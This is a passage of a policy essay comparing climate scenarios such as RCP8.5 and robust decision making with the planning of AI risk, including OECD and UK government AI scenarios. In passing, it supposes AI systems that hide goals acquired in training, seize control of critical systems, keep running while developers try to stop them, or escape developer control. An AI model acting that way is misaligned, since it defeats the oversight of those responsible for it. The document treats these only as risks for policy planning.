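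Neither result would directly test loss of control. A better question would be whether, before 2030, an AI system will keep operating for more than a week while its developer is trying to stop it. Suppose someone worried about AI gives this a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 3%. If it happens, the evidence favours the worried person's view by ten to one, and the sceptic should become much more worried. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic's view by only about 1.4 to one (97/70), so the worried person should become only slightly less worried.

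The answers to such questions are useful only if the two sides make different predictions beforehand. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If their short-run forecasts about control also match the sceptics', nothing that happens by 2030 will show which side is right.

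## Whether climate-style scenarios suit AI risk

Climate scientists use scenarios because nobody knows what the world will emit in 2100. In 2026 the OECD and the UK government each published climate-style scenarios for AI. Climate scenarios are much older, and people misused the best-known one, RCP8.5, for more than a decade before scientists dropped it.

### How scientists make climate scenarios

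The most widely used scenarios come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), through which climate modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. Its latest round, CMIP7, will supply projections for the next IPCC report, due in 2028 or 2029. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, describe its seven scenarios. Scientists make and use them in four steps:

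- They start with a storyline about society, such as one in which countries become rivals and cooperate little, and put numbers on its population and economic growth.
- Teams with integrated assessment models turn the storyline into yearly emissions and land use up to 2100. Several teams attempt each scenario, and the organisers pick one version for everyone to use.
- Climate modellers feed those emissions into their own models. Because they all use the same inputs, any differences in the results come from the models or from chance variations in the weather.
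- Other researchers use the resulting temperatures and rainfall to estimate the effects on harvests, floods and health.

The second step deliberately leaves out the economic damage climate change would cause. This makes the hottest scenarios less realistic, but it stops researchers from counting the same damage twice in the fourth step.

Radiative forcing connects the storylines to the climate models. It is the extra heating, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the planet. Very different societies can produce the same forcing. The NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt points out in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that a climate modeller needs to know the emissions but not the politics behind them. Researchers can therefore combine one set of climate results with many storylines.

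### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

In 2011, scientists published four greenhouse gas pathways, each named after its radiative forcing in 2100, with RCP8.5 the highest. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Trump’s false claims about the IPCC and ‘RCP8.5’ climate scenario*, explain that its developers wanted a pathway around the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Emissions had grown by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly half, so rapid growth didn't look absurd. But in RCP8.5 the growth lasted all century. Carbon dioxide emissions tripled and coal use rose fivefold, partly because people turned coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short.

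Many researchers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Two senior American scientists still defended that description as "100% accurate" in 2021, in a passage that Pielke (2026) quotes in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*. RCP8.5 does describe a world that keeps burning fossil fuels and has no climate policy, but so do many other scenarios, some with emissions as low as those of RCP4.5, the second-lowest of the four paths.

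The label matters because analysts measure the benefit of climate policy against whichever scenario they call business as usual. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming. If the world would otherwise warm by 4.7°C, as in the top scenario, limiting warming to 2°C avoids about 18 units of damage (22 − 4). If it would otherwise warm by 3.5°C, which is about the average for scenarios without climate policy, the same limit avoids only about 8 units (12 − 4). Using the top scenario as the baseline more than doubles the apparent benefit.

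There were also good reasons to run climate models on such a high path. Gavin Schmidt notes that the IPCC wanted to average what the models showed at 3°C and 4°C of warming, and enough models reached those levels only under the highest scenario. A strong signal is also easier to distinguish from natural variability. His other example is less convincing because it relies on one error cancelling out another. Ice sheet models melt Greenland too slowly even under RCP8.5, so he suggests that excessive forcing might give a more realistic result.

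Critics tried for years to stop the misuse. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that such growth in coal was exceptionally unlikely. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Pielke and Ritchie's *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021) called the misuse "pervasive and consequential". SSP5-8.5 succeeded RCP8.5 in 2017, and in April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues declared its emissions "implausible", citing cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions.

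Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, so the differences in warming come from emissions:

| | SSP5-8.5 | New High | New Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | None | Governments roll back current policies | Policies stay as they were in 2025 |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 126 | 55 | 34 |
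| Total emissions, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | About 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Median warming in 2100 | 4.7°C | 3.3°C | 2.9°C |

The top scenario now has about half the total emissions of the old one and 1.4°C less warming. The bottom of the range has risen slightly, because emissions didn't start falling quickly in 2020 as the old lowest scenario required. Even the new Very Low scenario peaks at around 1.8°C of warming before cooling.

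Dropping SSP5-8.5 doesn't rule out 4°C of warming. The 5th to 95th percentile range for the High scenario is 2.6 to 4.4°C, and the top of that range exceeds 4°C because the climate may be more sensitive than scientists' best estimate. Even under the Medium scenario, Hausfather puts the chance of 4°C at about 3% by 2100 and 25% by 2150.

### Whether the retirement shows error or progress

President Trump said in May that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues reply that the IPCC neither develops nor owns the scenarios, and that RCP8.5 was never a prediction. This is a good defence of the climate modellers, but not of people who told the public that the world was heading for RCP8.5.

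Pielke, in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy*, also rejects the claim that the world has escaped RCP8.5. He compares the scenario to a projection of his son's height. His son grew a foot between the ages of 12 and 16 and at that rate would have been nine feet tall by 28, but nobody deserves credit for preventing growth that was never going to continue. Pielke's main evidence is that RCP8.5 would require about five times the world's proven coal reserves.

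The reserves argument is good but not decisive. Proven reserves are the deposits companies can extract at current prices with current technology, so they can grow when prices rise. In the comments under Gavin Schmidt's post, Pielke himself quotes a statement that fossil fuel use in the new High scenario would also considerably exceed total reserves. Still, a fivefold increase in coal reserves is a lot to expect.

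Liebreich argues in *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox* that a 2006 Chinese energy-efficiency target should have ruled out RCP8.5 before it was published. That seems too harsh, because global emissions roughly tracked RCP8.5 until the early 2010s.

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather and colleagues argue that RCP8.5, the old worst-case scenario, was never likely, and that the world has made real progress. Warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5. But the average scenario without climate policy gave about 3.5°C of warming, only 0.7°C above the 2.8°C they were then using for current policies. They count that 0.7°C as progress, but not the other 1°C, because it was never likely to happen.

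Their estimate could be wrong in either direction. Some of the scenarios they averaged already included cheaper clean energy, which would make the estimate understate progress. It would overstate progress if, as Pielke thinks, all the scenarios of that period wrongly assumed a return to coal. But AEI's *the battle for climate science and policy past and why it matters*, which agrees with him about RCP8.5, says coal use in the most optimistic no-policy scenario was broadly in line with the long-run trend. The estimate also has some independent support, since the research group Climate Action Tracker's figure for warming under current policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026.

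"Both" is therefore the best answer. The main error was in how researchers chose and described one scenario, RCP8.5. This affects studies that used RCP8.5 to estimate the harm from doing nothing, but not estimates of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. Pielke is right that those studies need to be re-examined, though their results may still be useful as estimates of what would happen at 4 or 5°C of warming.

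The slow correction is harder to excuse. Gavin Schmidt says that banks and consultants have treated CMIP scenarios as predictions, and that taking about a decade to update the scenarios makes this worse. He thinks they could be updated annually if someone paid for it.

### The OECD's four AI scenarios

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, wrote the OECD's scenarios after reviewing research and interviewing nine technical experts. A larger expert group then reviewed the drafts. They extended METR's data on task lengths to make each scenario more concrete:

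| Scenario | What happens to task lengths | Software tasks AI can do by mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | They double once more, then stop growing | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery |
| Progress continues | They keep doubling at the current rate | 24 days | Moore's law |
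| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | DNA sequencing |

The times are 50% time horizons as METR defines them. The "accelerates" scenario uses the same kind of curve that titotal criticised in *AI 2027*. Hobbs and colleagues also score AI in each scenario on nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotics, where 5 out of 5 is roughly human level. According to the OECD, their work contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

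The "stalls" scenario was already out of date when Hobbs and colleagues published it in February 2026, using information available up to October 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (UK Government Office for Science, 2026) reports that by that month, METR's estimate of the length of software tasks AI could do was about 12 hours, three times the four hours that the "stalls" scenario allows for 2030. The best models can now do tasks that take a person about 40 hours. METR's measurements are unreliable at that length, but they would have to be ten times too high for the four-hour limit to be right.

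AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues reported that AI had gone from 2% to 20% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and by September 2026 its score had reached 94%. In their 2030 scenario where progress stalls, AI can do only "some university level mathematics".

AI may soon exceed the "slows" scenario. The scenario's "2 days" seems to mean 48 hours of work, because doubling from two hours every seven months gives roughly 500 hours by mid-2030, close to the 24 full days in the "continues" scenario. Even at that older, slower pace, AI would go from 40-hour tasks to 48-hour tasks in about two months.

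AI progress could still stall. Hobbs and colleagues say it could continue rapidly until 2027 and then stop. They also expected the fastest progress in software and mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about robots or social skills. But anyone who wants to plan for a plateau now needs a scenario in which AI levels off at a higher level of capability.

### The UK government's five

GO-Science first made a set of AI scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five important uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. Analysts removed the combinations that didn't make sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

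The set GO-Science published in June 2026 uses the same basic method, with new evidence and a sixth uncertainty. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Progress slows after 2028 in both "Slow Burn", where defences mostly hold, and "Open Frontier", where powerful open models help attackers. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks, but it pushes large numbers of them out of work only in "Transformation Economy". In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, hides goals it picked up in training and gains significant control over critical systems.

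AI improves in all five scenarios, and even a capability score of 1 means AI that is substantially better than today's. Four months earlier, the OECD had treated a plateau as plausible. The evidence since October 2025 favours the UK's higher starting point, but leaving out a plateau is still a gap. For example, a finance ministry that expects AI to raise tax revenue should check what happens if AI stops improving. "Slow Burn" partly covers this case because it includes a market correction and minimal economic gains.

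GO-Science wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline. A team can test how a policy would perform in each scenario, or add detail about its own field, such as schools or hospitals. The scenarios leave out UK government action so that departments can add their own, much as climate scenarios leave out climate damage so that other researchers can add it.

### The dispute over probabilities

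None of these scenarios comes with a probability. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that estimating one would require subjective judgements that climate researchers don't agree on. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of their four futures. GO-Science left likelihoods outside the scope of its report and argued that more data or calculation can't resolve deep uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because a few months of new data ruled out the OECD's four-hour plateau.

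Still, it's hard to write scenarios without some judgement about likelihood. Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible chance of happening, and expect their highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. The IPCC's 2021 report assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, yet it called the likelihood of the highest one low. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed thought a wide range of outcomes was possible but mostly expected something like "slows" or "continues", which the list of four scenarios alone doesn't show.

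Readers who aren't given probabilities for a set of scenarios tend to supply their own, and may treat every scenario as equally likely. Equal weighting gives the OECD's set a 50% chance that progress stalls or slows and a 25% chance that it accelerates. It gives the UK's set a 40% chance of slower progress and a 20% chance of take-off. These numbers come from how each team divided up the possibilities. Climate scenarios have the same problem. The seven new ones average 2.3°C of warming in 2100, well below the 2.9°C expected under current policies, because three of the seven explore low emissions.

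A good argument against assigning probabilities to scenarios is that governments influence which one comes true. If scientists gave the Medium climate scenario an 80% chance, a government might treat its own future policy as already settled. But forecasters can avoid this problem by giving separate estimates with and without a new policy.

Any probabilities attached to AI scenarios would still rest mostly on judgement, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out. Even so, publishing rough ranges from named experts alongside the scenarios would probably do more good than harm. The ranges would make it harder to present an extreme case as the expected one. A government could also compare them with the probability at which a precaution becomes worthwhile, which it can't do with scenarios alone.

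### Where the comparison breaks down

The first problem is that AI has nothing like radiative forcing. Climate scientists can add up the effects of methane and carbon dioxide because they can calculate from physics how much heating each one causes. The nearest candidates for AI are computing power, task lengths and the OECD's nine scores, but these only measure inputs or capabilities. Two countries with equally capable AI could face very different risks if one of them let it run the power grid without supervision. Nobody knows how much extra monitoring would make up for a doubling in task length. The UK's six scores cover more of what matters, but no established model can convert a security score of 2 into a number of cyberattacks.

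AI scenarios also include the consequences from the start. Climate scenarios supply emissions, and independent teams then calculate the warming, which may be higher or lower than expected. "Take-Off" assumes that AI will have hidden goals and gain control of critical systems. A department can use it to test whether its plans would cope, but not to find out whether rapid progress would lead to loss of control. That limit is a fair reason to rely more on climate scenarios. The UK set also has no scenario that combines a take-off with good security, so readers might wrongly conclude that the two can't occur together.

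AI scenarios also go out of date much faster. CMIP replaces its scenarios every six or seven years. GO-Science made its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later.

People could easily misuse an extreme AI scenario as they misused RCP8.5. "Take-Off" and *AI 2027* are vivid and specific, so people may quote them as forecasts. Researchers might favour them too, since a very dangerous system makes a clearer test of a safety method, just as RCP8.5 gave climate researchers a stronger signal. A ministry that doesn't want to regulate AI could also misuse the mild extreme, by planning for "Slow Burn" and calling it the realistic case.

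### What AI researchers could borrow

AI scenarios need to be revised on a fixed schedule, probably every six months, and need a statement of how recent their evidence is. Revising them should be easier than revising climate scenarios, because nobody has to run the results through dozens of climate models on supercomputers. Much of the work would be checking each scenario against new data.

Common inputs would help even without an equivalent of radiative forcing. An international body could publish agreed figures for computing power, spending, the length of tasks AI agents can complete and how often they misbehave, with a few possible future paths for each. Separate teams could then use these inputs to estimate the effects on cyberattacks, jobs and human control. Wide differences between their estimates would reveal structural uncertainty that a single team's scenario would not show.

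Sharing inputs can spread one bad assumption through a whole field. A small group may also end up choosing the assumptions. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke counts 29 creators of a dataset for the new climate scenarios, 16 of whom are affiliated with two institutes. CMIP partly addresses this by asking several teams to model each scenario and keeping the alternative versions. An AI project should do the same and include teams that disagree about how dangerous AI is.

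Scenarios should also come with rules for retiring them. RCP8.5 had none, so critics had to argue for years about whether it was still plausible. The OECD could have said in advance that it would withdraw the "stalls" scenario once AI could reliably do tasks twice as long as the scenario allowed for 2030. METR's 12-hour figure would then have prompted a review in the month of publication. High scenarios need such rules too. If "Take-Off" included predictions of AI capabilities for the end of 2027 and 2028, its authors would have to revise or drop it when progress fell well short. Without interim predictions, they could keep postponing the date.

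Clear labels take little effort to add, though they won't stop all misuse. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that their Medium scenario isn't the most likely one and that their High scenario isn't business as usual. Pielke welcomes the second warning but expects some people to ignore it.

The most useful practice to borrow may be the IPCC's way of reporting what happens at 2, 3 or 4°C of warming, whichever scenario leads there. Researchers could likewise study the effects of AI with a particular capability, without tying the results to a date. A study of how hospitals would cope with AI that could break into most of their computers would be useful whether such AI arrived in 2027 or 2035.

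## Whether robust decision making suits AI risk

A government that has scenarios but no probabilities for them still has to choose a policy. Planners who deal with climate and disaster risks often use robust decision making, which tests strategies across many possible futures and prefers those that do acceptably in most of them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed it around 2000 at RAND, an American research organisation. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the method's aim as improving decisions rather than predictions.

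If robust decision making works for AI, a government could act without settling whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that nobody can support such figures would then matter much less.

### How the method works

Most policy analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe running the analysis backwards, by starting with a plan and searching for the futures in which it fails. One of their examples is a water supplier in Southern California, the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, whose 2005 plan took no account of climate change. The steps went like this:

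- Frame the decision. The agency and RAND set out the goals, the options and the main uncertainties, such as future rainfall and the price of imported water. They counted the plan as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the best estimate, including the cost of shortages.
- Run the plan across many futures. A computer model worked out its cost in 200 cases, each with different assumptions.
- Find where it fails. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Most failures needed three things to happen together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water.
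- Revise it. If the agency checked supply and demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large, the same plan failed in only about 30 cases. Adding more recycling and storing more water from wet years reduced this to 25.
- Compare the trade-offs. Adopting every improvement at once would have prevented almost all the failures, but it was also the hardest option to carry out. The agency settled for 25.

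Lempert and colleagues report that the new plan won support even from local people who doubted climate change. These people only had to agree that preparing for a drought was worth the trouble, not on how likely one was. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust when experts are sure to be surprised. Arguments about the probability of AI doom seem to be a good example of this.

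The method can also expose unexamined assumptions. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated it would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the guarantee would save money at almost any other level of compensation. Estimates of AI risk contain similar assumptions, such as how much safety work companies would do without a law.

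Robust decision making is harder to apply to AI because it needs a model that connects policies to outcomes, and AI risk has nothing comparable to RAND's water model. Lempert and colleagues would reply that their models only trace what follows from each set of assumptions and don't have to predict anything. That lowers the standard a model has to meet, but if the model leaves out the way a policy would fail, running it more times won't reveal that failure.

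### Regret in a small example

The steps don't specify how to choose when no strategy does well in every future. One common approach compares strategies by regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future.

Suppose a government is choosing between three approaches to AI and considers three futures. The table shows the loss in each future, in made-up units, with the regret in brackets:

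| | Benign | Harmful | Severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 (0) | 40 (25) | 100 (75) | 75 |
| Moderate rules | 5 (5) | 15 (0) | 50 (25) | 25 |
| Strict rules | 20 (20) | 22 (7) | 25 (0) | 20 |

A rule known as minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here means strict rules.

If the government gives the benign future a 90% chance, the harmful one 9% and the severe one 1%, the average loss is 4.6 units with no action, 6.35 with moderate rules and 20.23 with strict rules, so no action is best on average. Strict rules can't be best on average unless the severe future has at least a 22% chance, but minimax regret selects them even if that chance is one in a million.

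Strict rules might also backfire, for example by moving AI development to a less careful country. If a fourth future is included in which the losses are 30 for no action, 35 for moderate rules and 90 for strict rules, the largest regret from strict rules rises to 60, while that from moderate rules stays at 25. The government should now choose moderate rules, even though it has learned nothing about how likely any future is, because someone decided that the fourth was plausible enough to include. Choosing which futures to include therefore influences the decision as probabilities did before.

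The answer can also change when someone proposes another option, even a bad one. In the example with the original three futures, a minister might suggest subsidising AI, which would bring a gain of 10 units in the benign future but losses of 60 and 120 in the others. The subsidy's largest regret is 95, so the government rejects it. But the best possible result in the benign future is now a gain of 10, which raises the largest regret from strict rules to 30. The government now chooses moderate rules, whose largest regret is still 25, because of a proposal it rejected.

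### A hundred versions of climate economics

In July 2026, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues applied minimax regret to climate policy on a much larger scale in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They divided an integrated assessment model into four parts and collected published versions of each: five accounts of population, growth and emissions, two climate models, two versions of the cost of cutting emissions, and five damage formulas. Combining these in every possible way gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 models.

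For each model, they worked out the emissions policy that would be best if that model were right. They then tried all 100 policies in all 100 models and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 pairs:

regret = welfare from the best policy for that model − welfare from the policy tried

Within each model, Rennels and colleagues assigned probabilities to uncertain quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and averaged over the results. They declined only to say how likely each model was to be right. Using probabilities for parameter uncertainty but not for structural uncertainty seems a sensible way to treat links with different amounts of evidence behind them.

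The policy with the smallest maximum regret stops net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the 100 policies take longer than that, and 30% take until after 2100. Under the chosen policy, expected warming peaks at 2.2°C on average and at no more than 2.6°C in any of the models. Across all the policies, the average is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

Cutting emissions too slowly caused much more regret than cutting them too fast. Policies that allowed about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount had about four times the average regret, and about 15 times the largest regret, of policies that allowed 500 billion tonnes less than the ideal amount.

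The worst regrets came mainly from combining high emissions with one of the five damage formulas, in which warming permanently lowers the economy's growth rate. Economists still disagree about whether such growth effects exist, as the dispute over the Kotz paper showed. The formula also gives odd results over long periods. Cold countries such as Mongolia could become thousands of times richer by 2300, so Rennels and colleagues had to cap the gains at 500%.

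It is reasonable to use this formula because the purpose is to prepare for the possibility that it is right. But anyone who accepts a climate policy that depends on a contested damage formula can't dismiss an AI policy merely because it depends on a contested model of catastrophe. They can still object that the parts of the climate analysis come from published research, and that there is far less research on AI risk to combine.

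Rennels and colleagues also calculated the best policy if all 100 models were equally likely. It stops net emissions nearly 30 years later than the minimax policy, and they attribute the gap to aversion to regret. That may be only partly right, because of another result in the study. They looked for the policy with the smallest average regret, and it also stops emissions in 2050. A policy's average regret is:

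average regret = average welfare from the best policies − average welfare from this policy

The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the smallest average regret also has the highest average welfare. The equal-likelihood calculation also maximizes average welfare, yet the two answers are almost 30 years apart. The most likely explanation is that the regret rules were applied only to the 100 policies, each designed for a single model, while the equal-likelihood calculation covered every possible policy. This restriction may therefore account for some of the gap, and searching every possible policy for the smallest maximum regret would show how much.

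The faster cuts remained the better choice under a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the future. But Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that their policies never change as people learn, and that they had few usable models of what cutting emissions costs. The two they used come from the same version of DICE and differ mainly in when removing carbon dioxide from the air becomes possible. The study therefore includes many ways for slow cuts to go wrong but few for fast cuts. Adding a future in which rapid cuts caused a political backlash might change the answer, as adding the fourth future did in the AI example.

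### Hidden probabilities

Lempert and his colleagues look more often for strategies that do well enough in a wide range of futures than for strategies that minimize the maximum regret. Philosophers call the first approach robust satisficing, and Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether it avoids probabilities. Saying that one strategy does well in more futures than another requires counting the futures, which gives each one the same weight.

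In the AI example, suppose any loss of up to 30 units is acceptable. Strict rules pass in three of the four futures, and the other two options pass in two each. Now suppose an analyst splits the backfire future into three versions, depending on which country takes the lead in AI, with the same losses in each. Strict rules still pass in three futures, but no action passes in four out of six. The government would switch from strict rules to doing nothing because the analyst described one possibility in more detail.

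Minimax regret avoids this problem because copying a future doesn't change the largest regret. But the most extreme future alone can determine which option is chosen.

A government could test policies against sets of probabilities instead of individual futures. It might collect every set that fits the evidence and choose the policy with an acceptable average result under most of them. But this may still require deciding how much weight each set gets, and weighting them produces the single estimate that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. For example, giving equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% results in an estimate of 1.69%.

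Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible answer to the objection. The evidence may be too vague to support any exact probability, in which case none of the sets is correct. Measuring how many sets favour a policy is then different from judging how likely each set is to be correct. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure how convincing this answer is, and they think the objection is harder to escape when people count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

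The method can still be useful despite its hidden weights, but analysts should publish the list of futures and check whether merging, splitting or removing some of them changes the answer. They shouldn't call a policy robust if it performs best under only one way of dividing up the possibilities.

### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a government should accept a policy that is good enough instead of choosing the one that is best under the most sets of probabilities. The economist Herbert Simon, who popularized satisficing, was thinking of people who search through options one at a time and stop when they find a decent one, because searching takes effort. That doesn't explain why a government should satisfice when it already knows all its options.

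They suggest a justification based on voting, in which each set of probabilities has a vote. In their climate example, 60% of the voters prefer a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. If someone divides the combination into two versions, one with larger subsidies and one with smaller, its supporters split 30–30 and the tax wins. This doesn't happen if voters can approve every option they find acceptable. Vote splitting is a serious problem in policy because almost any proposal comes in dozens of versions.

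The argument works only if the standard for "acceptable" is fixed in advance. Lempert and his colleagues usually define it in terms of regret, which changes with the list of options, as it did when the minister proposed subsidies. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold, especially for catastrophes. If runaway warming made Earth uninhabitable, or humans lost control of AI, and no policy could have prevented it, nobody's choice would have caused any regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

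A fixed threshold has problems too, because somebody has to choose it and the choice affects the result. In the four-future example, strict rules pass most often when the limit is 30 units, but moderate rules pass in every future when the limit is 50. Counting passes and failures also ignores how bad the failures are. Taking no action won in the six-future version even though it had the worst loss, 100 units. If that loss stands for extinction, a policy shouldn't win by doing well in the other futures.

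Mogensen and Thorstad accept that another voting method might be better still. They also point out that robust decision making is too new for anyone to have seen how its long-range decisions turn out. This applies to climate policy as much as to AI.

### A pilot for AI crises

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (April 2026) judged that the suitability of robust decision making and similar techniques for the most advanced AI was "largely untested" and depended heavily on context. Four months later, in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried out some principles of robust decision making on the question of what a government would need to be able to do in a crisis, rather than which AI laws to pass.

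They covered four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber attacks that use AI. For each kind, they picked three features with two possible values each and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations, aiming for variety rather than likelihood. For loss of control, the features were whether AI was in a few hands or many, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. Scenarios chosen without such a system can be too similar. In an older American list of 15 national disaster scenarios, 12 involved terrorism.

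Mengesha and colleagues then listed 65 things a government might need to do, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. They had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. They judged whether each capability would be relevant in a scenario, whether a competent government could manage it without preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. Five decision rules turned these ratings into priorities:

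| Rule | When a capability counts |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's survival |

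Most of the rules gave similar rankings, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing AI systems already in use came first, counting in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions counted in only 4%.

If most rules agree, a government could start preparing before it decides how cautious to be. But the rules agree partly because no-regret, do-no-harm, load-bearing and worst-case all require an effectiveness score of at least 2, to which each adds different conditions. Decisive-only, the one rule that disagrees, requires a 3. A rule that compared each capability's benefit with its price would be a better test of the agreement.

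The ratings also suggest that governments would generally need to prepare all but one of the 13 capabilities in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could ruin the response.

Mengesha and colleagues describe these results as tentative and acknowledge their limits. Their ratings are partly guesses, because no government has faced most of these crises. They do not weight the scenarios, so their choice of scenarios determines how much each kind of outcome counts. When several scenarios fitted a combination, they favoured the more severe one. Each of their scenarios fits at least two of the UK government's five AI scenarios, but most are closer to "Take-Off" than to "Slow Burn". This selection is reasonable for planning emergency responses, but it would bias a study of whether governments should restrict AI.

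The pilot also had no computer model in which to test plans, so it relied on people's judgement where RAND had used calculations from its water model. The pilot therefore shows that a small team can frame the problem and rank the options, but it doesn't show that anyone can discover unexpected ways for an AI policy to fail. Helgeson argues that much of the value of methods for deep uncertainty comes from how they structure a decision, so the pilot may still have captured some of that value.

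The usual alternative is to rank risks by likelihood and impact, which can exclude unfamiliar dangers from the start. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the UK's risk register leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an annual chance below 1 in 100,000. Extinction from AI would probably pass the likelihood test, since even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year if the risk is spread evenly. The two-year limit is the greater obstacle, and it would also exclude most future climate damage. Yet the UK has an emissions target for 2050, so its government can plan further ahead than that.

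Planning around the most likely danger can also fail when that danger takes an unexpected form. Pandemic influenza topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did.

### Whether low-regret AI policies exist

Some AI policies seem worth having in almost any future, and better cybersecurity is probably the clearest example. It protects against human criminals as well as any AI agents that try to escape their developers' control, so the money isn't wasted if the agents turn out to be harmless. The UN panel's view that basic security was overlooked before the 2026 Hugging Face breach strengthens the case.

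Mengesha and colleagues suggest two other cheap steps: deciding in advance which institution would lead the response to each kind of crisis, and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour such policies although they don't think an AI catastrophe is likely, which is some evidence that the case for these policies doesn't depend on expecting one.

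*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller intend the strategy to work whatever course AI takes, and explicitly don't want to slow AI down. The resilience part looks like a low-regret policy. The military part is less clearly low-regret, because preparing for a rival's weapons could encourage the rival to build more.

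A low-regret measure can still cost more than it saves on average. Suppose an emergency response team costs 1 unit in every future and saves 3 units in the harmful future and 10 in the severe one. The government's maximum regret is 1 unit if it creates the team and 9 if it doesn't, so minimax regret favours the team. But with the earlier probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the team saves only 0.37 units on average, less than it costs. In the benign future, twenty such measures would cost as much as strict rules.

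A government can justify a policy without estimating the risk if the policy's benefits in ordinary times exceed its costs. For other policies, it still needs at least a rough idea of whether the risk is above the break-even probability, at which the expected benefits equal the costs.

Low-regret policies may also be too weak for the worst futures. In the example's severe future, taking no action leads to a loss of 100 units, and the response team reduces that loss by only a tenth. The pilot suggests a similar gap. Mengesha and colleagues looked for capabilities that only the existential scenarios required and found just one family, which was the ability to contain AI models, the systems already in use, computing power and infrastructure. Those powers are much more controversial than choosing a lead agency. A government that adopts only policies everyone can agree on may therefore be badly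 prepared for loss of control, even if it is well prepared for moderate problems.

### Whether slowing AI development can be robust

Like the strict rules in the example, slowing AI development gives up benefits if AI is safe and could prevent a disaster if AI is dangerous. Whether it counts as robust depends largely on how badly it might backfire. With the four futures above, minimax regret favours strict rules if they lose less than 55 units in the backfire future. If they lose 90 units in that future, it favours moderate rules, unless moderate rules lose more than 85 units in the severe future instead of 50.

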